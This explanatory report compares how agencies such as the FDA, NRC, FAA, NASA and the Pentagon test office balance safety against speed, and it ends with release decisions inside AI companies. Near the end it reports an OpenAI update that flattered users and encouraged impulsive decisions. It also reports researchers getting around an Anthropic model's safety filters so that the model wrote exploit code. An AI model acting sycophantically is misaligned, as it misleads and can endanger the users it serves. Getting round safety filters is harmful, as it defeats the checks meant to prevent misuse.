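The opposite criticism is that the agency's caution killed people. Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, has long argued that delays at the FDA fill an "invisible graveyard". Marks accepted part of the argument, saying in September 2020 that the agency would not "require the bar to be so high as to cost lives" (Friends of Cancer Research, 2020).

The clearest failure involved tests. The health secretary's emergency declaration on 4 February 2020 meant that university and hospital laboratories needed FDA authorization to use COVID-19 tests they had developed themselves. In ordinary times the FDA rarely interfered with such tests. The CDC had the only authorized test, and the kits it sent to state laboratories gave faulty results. The FDA waited until 29 February to let qualified laboratories start testing before they were authorized. So for more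 than three weeks, an emergency power meant to speed things up kept these laboratories from using their own tests. No reliable estimate exists of how many deaths the delay caused, because that depends on what officials would have done with the results.

For vaccines, the dispute over delay is mostly about the 21 days between Pfizer's application and the FDA's decision. British regulators finished nine days sooner. Few doses existed in late November, and protection takes a couple of weeks to develop, so the wait caused far fewer deaths than the 42,000-plus found by multiplying those 21 days by the 2,000 or more Americans then dying each day.

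A better estimate starts with the people who got the first doses. About 5,000 nursing home residents a week were dying of COVID-19 in the worst weeks of that winter. If pharmacies had begun vaccinating them three weeks sooner, and this had prevented two-thirds of the deaths over three weeks, about 10,000 lives would have been saved. This generously assumes that enough doses and staff were ready, when in fact fewer than 3 million doses had been given by the end of December, against a target of 20 million.

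The case for the longer review depends on trust. A Health Affairs study estimated that vaccination had averted up to 140,000 American deaths by early May 2021, and a Commonwealth Fund analysis put the figure at about 279,000 by the end of June. If a hastier decision had led one in 20 of those who took the vaccine to refuse it, and the benefit had shrunk in proportion, 7,000 to 14,000 more people would have died, about as many as the faster decision would have saved. Nobody knows whether the effect would have been that large. Britain moved faster and still had high uptake, which suggests that a quick review need not reduce trust if people believe that scientists are in charge.

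The FDA could also have shortened the review without lowering its standard. It could have read the trial data in batches, as the British regulator did, and scheduled the advisory committee meeting sooner. Publishing the criteria in August would have left less time for a political fight.

The delay to AstraZeneca's vaccine is harder to judge. The company paused its trial in September 2020 after a volunteer fell ill. Britain let the trial resume within a week, but the American part did not resume until late October. The FDA never authorized the vaccine, which later proved to cause rare clots similar to those from Johnson & Johnson's. Its absence probably did little harm in the United States, because Pfizer and Moderna soon supplied enough doses. The same caution would have done far more harm in a country without those contracts.

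### Where the authorizations stand

Most of the pandemic's emergency permissions have ended or soon will. The FDA fully approved Pfizer's vaccine for people aged 16 and over in August 2021, but the emergency authorizations continued for other groups. On 27 August 2025 the agency revoked the last three, for the vaccines from Pfizer, Moderna and Novavax.

FDA's *Revocation of Emergency Use of Three Biological Products; Availability* (2025) attributes the revocations to the availability of approved vaccines for many of the same people and to widespread immunity, which had reduced severe illness and death. The agency stated that safety concerns were not the basis for its decision. It relied on the clause that permits revocation when "other circumstances" make it appropriate to protect public health, a much broader ground than the one it used for hydroxychloroquine. A power that lets an agency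 release a product early and correct its mistakes also lets a later administration withdraw the product for different reasons.

The approved vaccines cover a narrower group. The updated versions that the FDA approved in August 2026 are for people 65 and over and for younger people with a condition that raises their risk, according to CIDRAP's *FDA approves new COVID vaccines*. Pfizer's is approved from age 5, and one of Moderna's from six months. A healthy person under 65 can now get a vaccine only if a doctor or pharmacist will provide it outside its approved use.

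The declarations are also ending. On 29 June 2026 the health secretary determined that the circumstances behind them no longer existed. According to Goodwin's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026), the declarations for tests and other devices end on 26 December 2026, and the one for drugs and biological products ends on 29 June 2027. The emergency rules for tests will have lasted almost seven years. Makers who want to keep selling these products must get ordinary clearance or approval first. Pfizer, for example, has full approval of its antiviral Paxlovid for certain adults, but FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19)* still lists the drug under an emergency authorization for adolescents.

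## Separate safety offices and the agencies that were split

During the pandemic, the FDA's scientists had to weigh early access against caution inside one agency, under a commissioner the president could dismiss. After a failure, governments often give each goal its own organization instead. In the drone example, the army would move its testers from the commander's unit to a separate test command. The commander would then be responsible for getting updates out, the testers would be responsible for finding faults, and somebody above both would settle their disputes.

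Testers need more than a separate command to be independent. The command should be established by law, which only the legislature can repeal, because the next general can abolish a command created by army regulation. The testers also need a budget and staff that the commander can't cut, access to failure records without the commander's permission, and the right to publish, so that people outside the army can learn what the commander knew. Finally, they need the power to stop a release, or at least to hold it until someone senior signs off, because otherwise the commander can ship the update despite their findings.

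### Why agencies neglect one of their goals

The legal scholar Eric Biber argued in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) that agencies with several goals tend to neglect one that is hard to measure and conflicts with one that is easier to measure. The US Forest Service, for example, has to provide timber, recreation, clean water and wildlife habitat from the same forests, and some observers accuse it of favoring timber, which is easy to count. This is the same problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described for an engineer, but in a whole agency, and it can happen even if the officials are hardworking and no industry has captured them.

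An agency could fix this by finding better measures of the neglected goal. Biber doubted that many would, because an agency has to recruit people committed to its main mission, and those people carry on its habits.

Congress can respond by making the hard decisions itself, ordering the agency to collect better information, or splitting it. It can also keep the agency whole and give a second agency a say in its decisions. Biber calls the second agency a lobbyist if it can only make comments, which the first agency may ignore, and a regulator if its judgment is binding. The Fish and Wildlife Service acts as a regulator when another agency's plans might drive a species to extinction, and citizens can sue to enforce the law. Binding review protects the neglected goal better but brings more lawsuits. Biber thought splitting an agency was often not feasible because its goals are too entangled,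 as with managing visitors and protecting the air in Yosemite Valley.

### Nuclear power and the first split

A 1954 law made the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for promoting private nuclear reactors and also for licensing them and keeping them safe. In hearings that began in 1972, scientists from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted its standards for emergency cooling, and critics accused its leaders of playing down such doubts.

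In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). It gave safety and licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. People who wanted more reactors supported the split too, because the 1973 oil embargo had made energy development urgent. The law gave the regulator strong protection from political control. Its five commissioners serve fixed terms, no more than three may belong to one party, and the president may remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

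But the NRC started with the AEC's regulatory staff. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional outlook remained five years after the split, and that the NRC was too preoccupied with licensing plants to put safety first.

### The FAA and the 737 MAX

From 1958 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to both keep air travel safe and promote civil aviation. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people aboard, and later that year Congress removed the duty to promote. The legislators who negotiated the final text said they meant only to correct a public impression of conflict, not to change how the FAA worked. In 2009 Biber still listed the FAA among agencies with conflicting goals.

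The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it lets manufacturers' employees approve much of the work on its behalf. It used to appoint these employees individually and have them report to FAA engineers. Under a system the FAA created in 2005, Boeing came to select and manage them itself. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

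Boeing was in a hurry because Airbus was already selling a more fuel-efficient rival. It had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the 737 MAX. Boeing's engineers added software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions and relied on a single sensor. During development, they let it move the tail about four times as far. The FAA's test pilots knew about this change, but the Transportation Department's inspector general later found that key FAA certification engineers did not. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who acted for the FAA, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

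Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. Between the two crashes, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, roughly one every three years. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. China and the European Union grounded the MAX before the United States did.

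Delegation can be defended because company engineers know their designs best, and fatal accidents on US airlines became very rare while the FAA was delegating more. But delegation requires enough regulators to notice what the company leaves out. Although Congress had removed promoting aviation from the FAA's duties, many of the people doing its checks worked for a company that had a launch date to meet.

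In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each of these employees and set penalties for companies that put undue pressure on them. After a panel blew off a nearly new MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited Boeing to building 38 a month. Boeing wanted to build more, but the FAA did not raise the limit until October 2025.

### Offshore drilling

The Interior Department's Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated rig safety. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and spilling several million barrels of oil. About a month later, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar said the service had "three distinct and conflicting missions" and announced he would divide it. By October 2011 the department had one office for revenue, one for leasing and one for safety.

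Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, tested the belief behind this reform using the White House budget office's ratings of how well federal programs met their goals. Regulators that also had other duties scored worse, but agencies with several duties may have harder jobs, so this doesn't prove that combining duties caused the lower scores. Carrigan also concluded from the statistics, a formal model and a study of MMS that one combined agency can still be better than two, because tasks that serve conflicting goals may require close coordination.

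The Federal Reserve both sets interest rates and supervises banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics said it had neglected supervision and might be tempted to hide its mistakes by protecting weak banks. Its defenders replied that supervising banks gave it the data it needed to set interest rates. In 2010 Congress left both jobs with the Federal Reserve but created a vice chair for supervision.

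Carrigan also found that an agency's priorities depend partly on what politicians and the public want, whatever its structure. This limits what the offshore reform could do. The leasing and safety bureaus both report to the interior secretary, who still settles the conflict between them if a president wants more drilling. Separate bureaus do make the conflict easier to see, because safety officials raise objections that they might not have raised within a single agency, even if they are overruled.

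### Two chains of command at NASA

The engineers who judge whether a spacecraft is safe have to work closely with the people who fly it, so NASA separated the two inside one organization. After the Columbia accident, which happened while managers were under heavy schedule pressure, the accident board recommended a technical authority that would control safety requirements and waivers of them. It would get its funding directly from headquarters and have no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA set one up in 2005 and soon reorganized it. Engineering, safety and medical staff now have their own chains of command, separate from the program managers'. If the two sides can't agree, the dispute goes up to the administrator.

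The arrangement was tested before the shuttle Discovery's July 2006 launch, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted no because foam could still come off parts of the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew of a damaged shuttle could wait in the space station for rescue and that a delay would squeeze later flights into less time. The two officials did not appeal, and the flight went well. By this report's test the safeguard failed, because the launch went ahead. But the objection was on record, and one identifiable person had to give reasons for rejecting it, which had not happened with Columbia.

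The outcome was different in 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule developed thruster failures and helium leaks while taking two astronauts to the space station. Boeing argued that the capsule could bring them home safely. NASA decided in August to send it back empty, and the astronauts returned with SpaceX in March 2025. Starliner landed without trouble, but that doesn't show that NASA was wrong. NASA had another way to get the crew home, which made it much easier to refuse Boeing.

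### The powers of the Pentagon's test office

Congress gave the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) nearly every feature of independence. It created the office in 1983, after the Senate voted 91 to 5 for it. By then, the army had sent soldiers to Vietnam with M16 rifles that jammed, and was developing an anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, that kept failing its tests. The defense secretary canceled the Sergeant York in 1985, after operational tests.

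Under the U.S. Code, the director is a civilian whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. The president may dismiss the director but must tell Congress why. The director and staff are independent of the officials who buy weapons and may see any Defense Department record they consider necessary. The director can speak to the defense secretary without anyone else's approval and must report to Congress every year.

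The office also has some power to stop programs. Under a separate provision of the U.S. Code, a major weapons program may not begin operational tests until the director has approved the test plan in writing. The department may not decide on full-rate production until the tests are over and Congress has the director's report on them. The contractor's employees may help run the tests only in roles they would also have in combat, and a computer simulation alone doesn't count as a test.

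In Biber's terms, the director acts as a regulator when reviewing test plans but as a lobbyist when reporting on weapons. The director must report before full production, but the report doesn't have to be favorable. The law also allows the department to put a weapon into use before deciding on full production, in which case the director reports as soon as practicable afterward. Many weapons can be delivered before that decision. The F-35 fighter's operational tests ran years late, so the department could not approve full-rate production until March 2024. By then the department and U.S. allies had received about 1,000 of the aircraft from "low-rate" production.

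### The cut of May 2025

The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), which Hegseth issued on 27 May, ordered the office cut to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. It also put the office's senior civilian leaders on leave, ended its contractor support within seven days and named Carroll Quade, a Navy official, to perform the director's duties. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered rapid deployment, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

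Most of the saving must have come from contracts, because cutting 96 civilian posts would save only $24 million a year even if each cost $250,000. The 100 to 200 contractors came largely from nonprofit research centers and did much of the technical analysis.

Sources count the staff differently. The drop from 126 to 30 refers to authorized civilian posts, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reported that 106 of the 126 were filled. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 94 people before the cut, 82 of them civilians. A table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*, published on 30 June 2026, lists authorized civilian posts by unit. Its figures add up to 89 before the cut, so it evidently omits some posts, but it shows where the department restored staff.

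| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The cyber unit is almost back to its old size, while the land unit has about a quarter of its former posts.

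Some former officials thought a cut was reasonable. Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary under President Biden, called the office valuable but burdensome. He said it had expanded over the years and that scaling it back "might make some sense", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025). A former senior official told Defense One that equipment was unlikely to become less safe, because the military services run the tests themselves and write the first evaluations (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*). The official said a change in testing standards would be more worrying.

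William LaPlante, who oversaw weapons buying under Biden, disagreed. He called the office "the hammer" that makes the services test thoroughly, because they know it will tell Congress if they don't. Greg Zacharias, its former chief scientist, suspected that the aim was to rush out new programs, such as the Golden Dome missile defense system, without testers to find failures.

### What the smaller office can see

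The number of programs on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after years of ranging between 237 and 266. The cut in staff was not the only cause, since GAO found that some programs had finished testing, the department had canceled or merged others, and the office had decided that some no longer needed oversight, according to Military Times (2026). Public evidence doesn't show how many of these programs the office would have kept with its old staff. The dropped programs include the Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, which is meant to replace or supplement many of the Army's Black Hawk helicopters, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren.

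Each person has more to do, even though the list of programs is shorter. The office had about 2 programs per authorized civilian post before the cut, nearly 6 in June 2025 and nearly 4 after the partial recovery. Staff told GAO that they had to cover programs in fields they didn't know. When the contractors left, the staff also lost access for about two months to test data that a contractor kept for them, although the law entitled them to it throughout.

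The office also lost seniority. Its deputy directors used to be senior executives who ranked roughly with two-star generals, so they could argue with the services' program chiefs as near equals. More junior staff now do the deputies' work in addition to their own.

The largest gap is in the middle tier of acquisition, a fast track that skips many of the usual steps. In fiscal 2024 Congress gave the office $10.6 million to oversee more of these programs. By February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 programs. The law requires a check before full production for major programs. The director may designate other programs as major but doesn't have to. Staff told GAO they feared the services could use the fast track to avoid tests. GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee the fast track.

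GAO concluded that the cuts increased the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. Military Times pointed out that this is a risk, not a confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with an undetected problem. So far, none of the failures that critics predicted has become public, but a smaller test office would also be less likely to find such cases if they exist. Checking a sample of the weapons that left the list would provide the best evidence.

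In its annual report, DOT&E wrote that it had kept its objectivity and independence while supporting Hegseth's push to buy faster. It also proposed to reduce, "if not eliminate", the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. Overlapping the stages could save months, but the testers would rely more on data from the companies whose products they judge. Quade signed the report in March 2026, after the legal deadline of 31 January.

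### Reports without links

The report found that Kessel Run's software still lacked an operational test. On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The department said it did this to strengthen operational security, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026), a watchdog group. The reports were unclassified, and POGO found that on 17 August anyone who knew the addresses could still open the files on the same site, which is hard to reconcile with a security threat. The group posted its own copies and argued that the removal appeared to break federal law.

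Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, demanded an explanation, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Their letter also asked for the analysis behind the $300 million figure (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

Congress had already responded in December 2025 with a law that required the defense secretary to request "sufficient" money for the office to do its job and allowed the office to hire research centers again, as the current text in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* shows. But the secretary still has a large say in how much is sufficient. Congress also gave the office 60 days to explain how the cuts had affected testing, and the office had not done so by May 2026. It kept its legal powers but lost most of the people who exercised them.

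### Pressure returns to the nuclear regulator

Separating safety from promotion can also create the opposite problem. Like the Pentagon officials who sign authorizations, regulators who answer only for accidents have little reason to care about delay. Critics have long blamed the NRC's slow and costly reviews for the shortage of new reactors, although high construction costs and slow growth in demand also contributed. If coal plants supply the power instead, the NRC doesn't count the deaths from their air pollution.

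In July 2024 President Biden signed the ADVANCE Act, which passed with bipartisan support. It required the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would be efficient and would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. The new statement, adopted in January 2025, includes "enabling" the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology. Fifty years after Congress took promotion away from the safety regulator, it had restored a weaker version of that goal. When the two goals conflict, the word "unnecessarily" leaves the commissioners to decide which limits are necessary.

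On 23 May 2025 President Trump went further, ordering the NRC to write rules that set a deadline of 18 months for deciding on a new reactor and 12 months for extending the life of an existing one. The NRC could pause these deadlines only for an applicant's failings, and caps on the fees it charges would enforce them. Trump also ordered the commission to reconsider its radiation limits and cut staff, though it could add people to license new reactors. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, without giving a cause.

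Faster reviews aren't necessarily worse. In December 2025 the NRC finished its safety review for a TerraPower reactor in Wyoming about 18 months after accepting the application, well ahead of its original schedule. The commission has also refused weak applications, as in 2022, when the startup Oklo failed to supply enough safety information. A fixed time limit matters most in cases like Oklo's, where reviewers need more time to get answers. The FDA's experience suggests watching for approvals that bunch up just before the deadline. FDA scientists could extend a voucher review when they had doubts, but the nuclear order leaves less room for extensions.

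A second order that day had the Energy Department approve test reactors itself, with the aim of getting three running by 4 July 2026. The department inherited the half of the AEC that Congress separated from safety regulation in 1974. It has overseen its own research reactors for decades, so this was not new in principle. But the NRC must also give an expedited review to designs that the Energy or Defense Department has tested, and may not revisit risks those departments have already addressed.

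## Release decisions inside AI companies

AI companies have mostly decided for themselves when a model was ready to release, whereas a company in the United States must persuade an agency that a new drug or nuclear reactor is safe before selling or running it. The people who test a model answer to the same chief executive as the people who want to sell it, and a rival may soon launch a better model.

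The companies promise both goals in slightly different words. Google calls its approach "bold and responsible". In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company needed "harmony of safety and capabilities", as Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview that it wants to make sure "the benefits of our models exceed their costs", which at least implies that someone has to weigh one against the other. (A system card, or model card, is a company's published account of a model's abilities, tests and risks.)

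### The path to a launch

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI wrote after a bad release, describes the company's checks on ChatGPT updates in unusual detail. At the time, only some of those checks could stop an update.

| Check | What testers look at | Could it stop an update in April 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality | Only if managers chose to act on it |
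| Hands-on sessions with expert staff | Whether the model's behavior feels right | Only if managers chose to act on it |
| Safety tests | Help for malicious users, answers about suicide or health | Yes |
| Tests for false statements and deception | How often the model makes things up or misleads | Rarely, because OpenAI mostly used them to track progress |
| Small trials with real users | Thumbs up or down, preferences, usage | Only if managers chose to act on it |

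OpenAI also checks whether its most advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Staff and outsiders attack the models to find weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming.

At OpenAI, the results then go to the Safety Advisory Group as a scorecard of risks. The group advises the executives, who decide, but a board committee can delay a launch. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgment on how the model changes the company's risk assessment. Each company chooses whether to give outside testers, including government bodies, the model before launch.

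Executives can also choose how widely to release a model. They can let staff use it first, then selected customers, then everyone, and they can hold back its riskier features.

### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its new procedure for testing catastrophic risks. According to a Washington Post article carried by the Sun Journal, testers compressed the evaluations into a single week to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders, despite complaints from staff. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. One person told the Post, "We basically failed at the process."

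OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team gave the Post a more detailed defense. In April he had agreed with the executives that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that testing could start as soon as the model was ready.

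Rehearsing and agreeing on a fallback plan was much better than running out of time. The rehearsals let preparation overlap with development, and the fallback plan was a tie-break rule that executives had accepted before anyone knew the results. The plan let OpenAI keep the release date without having to release a model that had failed. But it dealt only with alarming results, and the Safety Advisory Group had been warned that it would have little time to analyze the results. A week is enough to run a list of tests, but it may not be enough to investigate an unexpected result.

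GPT-4o passed, as staff had expected, so nobody knows whether the executives would have honored the plan if the model had failed. The member of the testing team agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" and said the staff's conclusion was "Let's not do it again". The one-week figure is solid because both the critics and the company's own tester gave it.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* reports that more than 100 outside red-teamers, who between them spoke 45 languages, tested versions of the model from early March to late June 2024. The last weeks of testing came after the launch, but OpenAI had held back some audio and video features, so at least part of the late testing could still affect what the public got.

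### Days for o3

Less than a year later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers only days to evaluate its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI was under pressure from its competitors Meta, Google and xAI. The newspaper had spoken to eight people, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One tester called the haste reckless and said "this is when we should be more cautious, not less", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

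When a reporter for the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated safety framework. A framework sets out which tests a company plans to run, so this did not answer how long testers had.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the change, because OpenAI spent GPT-4's six months making the model safer as well as testing it, and it has automated many tests since. But automation can't speed up a biologist who needs three weeks to check in a lab whether the model's advice works. The reports don't show how much of the lost time came from such work, which OpenAI could have made clear by publishing the start and end dates of each test.

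OpenAI's own staff may not have known what the company had committed to. A former employee told Obsolete that safety work there was so compartmentalized that "I could never really tell what we had promised". Outsiders also could not easily tell who led the Safety Advisory Group. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal had been running it for two months.

### The update that flattered its users

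On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o that told people what they wanted to hear. It praised them, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Some expert testers told OpenAI before the launch that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, although none specifically identified flattery. The automated tests looked good, and users in the small trial liked the new version. OpenAI had no test for flattery at that stage, even though its written principles for the model discouraged it. Managers gave more weight to the test and trial results than to the testers' concerns, and launched the model.

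The trial measured whether users liked the model, and user approval had probably helped to cause the problem. OpenAI had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model, and people tend to reward agreement. The section on pay describes the same incentive problem among employees.

Small trials of chatbots miss rare harms, as small vaccine trials do, and in this case user ratings could also have hidden them. If flattery is dangerous for one user in 10,000, perhaps because they are about to stop taking their medication, a trial with 20,000 users would include about two such people, while a release to 500 million would reach about 50,000. Both people in the trial might well give the flattering replies a thumbs up.

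By Sunday 27 April something was clearly wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The safeguards before launch had failed, but OpenAI could withdraw the update within days because the model runs on the company's own computers.

OpenAI called the launch of its April update "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches over problems such as deception or an unhealthy personality, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user trials look good. This is a tie-break rule that favors caution. It would have stopped the April launch if managers had taken the testers seriously, but managers would still decide whether an impression was strong enough to block a release. The account is more believable than most corporate reports because OpenAI was admitting a mistake. But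 millions of users had already noticed the problem, so the account is weak evidence of how the company treats warnings that never become public.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card and said it beat rival models by "meaningful margins" on common tests. In 2023 Google had promised the White House that it would publish a safety report with every major release that advanced the state of the art, and it made similar promises to the G7 countries and at a summit in Seoul in 2024 (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Nolan and Kahn asked Google about these pledges, and a spokesperson said on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

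Google's head of product for Gemini gave a different reason the next day, according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. The company regarded the release as "experimental", though anyone could use it for free. Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the launch and a longer report in late June. Fortune reported that the company planned to publish a full safety report only "once per model family".

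In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, of a breach of trust. The company replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its testers included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). In April, it had not answered a question about whether the institute was one of its testers.

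Google said it tested the model before release. Nothing public contradicts that, and the late report doesn't show that the tests were late. But if the tests were finished, someone could have written the six-page report in a few days. Either nobody at Google treated the report as a condition of launch, or the results weren't ready to show. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, read the delay as a sign that companies were "releasing models too quickly".

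A company that pledges a safety report for each major release can still decide which releases count as major. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", and published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, so a publicly available model would count as deployed even if Google called it "experimental".

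### A fifth of the computing power

Releases compete with safety research for the same chips. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than humans. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by that month, spread over the next four years.

OpenAI's Superalignment team never got close to the 20 percent of computing power the company had pledged, according to six people who spoke to Fortune's Jeremy Kahn. It received a much smaller share in the quarterly budget, and executives repeatedly refused its requests for extra chips. The team still published research, including an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. In May 2024 its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within days of each other, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25. Leike wrote that safety had "taken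 a backseat to shiny products". According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team had received 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware.

Nobody had told the team how the 20 percent would be divided over the four years. If OpenAI had meant to spread it evenly, the team should have had 5 percent a year, and it got less than half of that. If OpenAI had meant to provide most of it in the fourth year, 1 or 2 percent in the first year was on schedule, and nobody could have said the promise was broken until 2027. OpenAI disbanded the team before then, so the promise went unmet on either schedule.

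Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and said OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They favored testing models already in development over theoretical work on future ones. That research strategy is defensible and could justify moving the chips elsewhere, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI had promised them.

### Why Anthropic held back Mythos

The clearest case of a company holding back its own model is Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Early in training, staff expected the model to be far more capable than earlier ones. For the first time, they spent 24 hours testing a model for dangerous behavior before letting most of the company use it. Staff began using it on 24 February.

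Anthropic found that its model Claude Mythos could discover unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write the code to exploit them, without human help. It therefore gave the model only to selected organizations that maintain important software, for defensive work under a program called Project Glasswing. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Claude Mythos* that only one earlier model, OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, had initially been withheld from the public in this way. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 as a general precaution, while Anthropic withheld Mythos because of specific abilities it had observed.

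Anthropic's written safety policy did not require this decision. The company stated in the system card that the decision "does not stem from" the policy, which covers other dangers, such as biological weapons. So its most expensive precaution depended on its executives' judgment, and different executives could have decided otherwise under the same rules.

It is harder to say how much Anthropic gave up. It lost sales for two months, which matters in a race with OpenAI and Google. But in announcing the model, Anthropic also told every large customer that it had the most powerful hacking model in the world, and a limited release needs fewer chips. There is no public sign that anyone senior wanted a full release and was overruled, so the episode is weaker evidence of a working safeguard than it looks.

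Anthropic also had a way to sell the model later. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5 but has filters that pass risky questions about hacking, biology or chemistry to an older, weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quoted Anthropic's Dianne Penn saying that the filters were "deliberately more conservative" than necessary, so some harmless questions would also go to the older model. Fable cost twice as much as Anthropic's previous top models. In September the company released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 the same way, according to their *System Card* (2026).

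Restricting access lets a company earn money from most uses of a model while it works out how to handle the dangerous ones. This approach depends on whether the company's filters block the dangerous uses.

### When the government stepped in

Three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company couldn't check nationality quickly enough, so it switched off both new models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter contained no details of the security concern.

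Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the filters and used it to identify several software flaws, and that in one case the model wrote code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor, that other public models could find them too, and that testers had spent thousands of hours on the filters without finding a method that defeated them broadly. It said applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new models. It still supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, under a law with clear and fair procedures.

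The government lifted the order on 30 June, and the models returned the next day, as Anthropic announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. If the technique still works once in 200 attempts, someone who tries it 300 times has more than a three-in-four chance of succeeding. Anthropic therefore also monitors users and keeps their data for 30 days to spot people who keep trying. Bove (2026) described the settlement as a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

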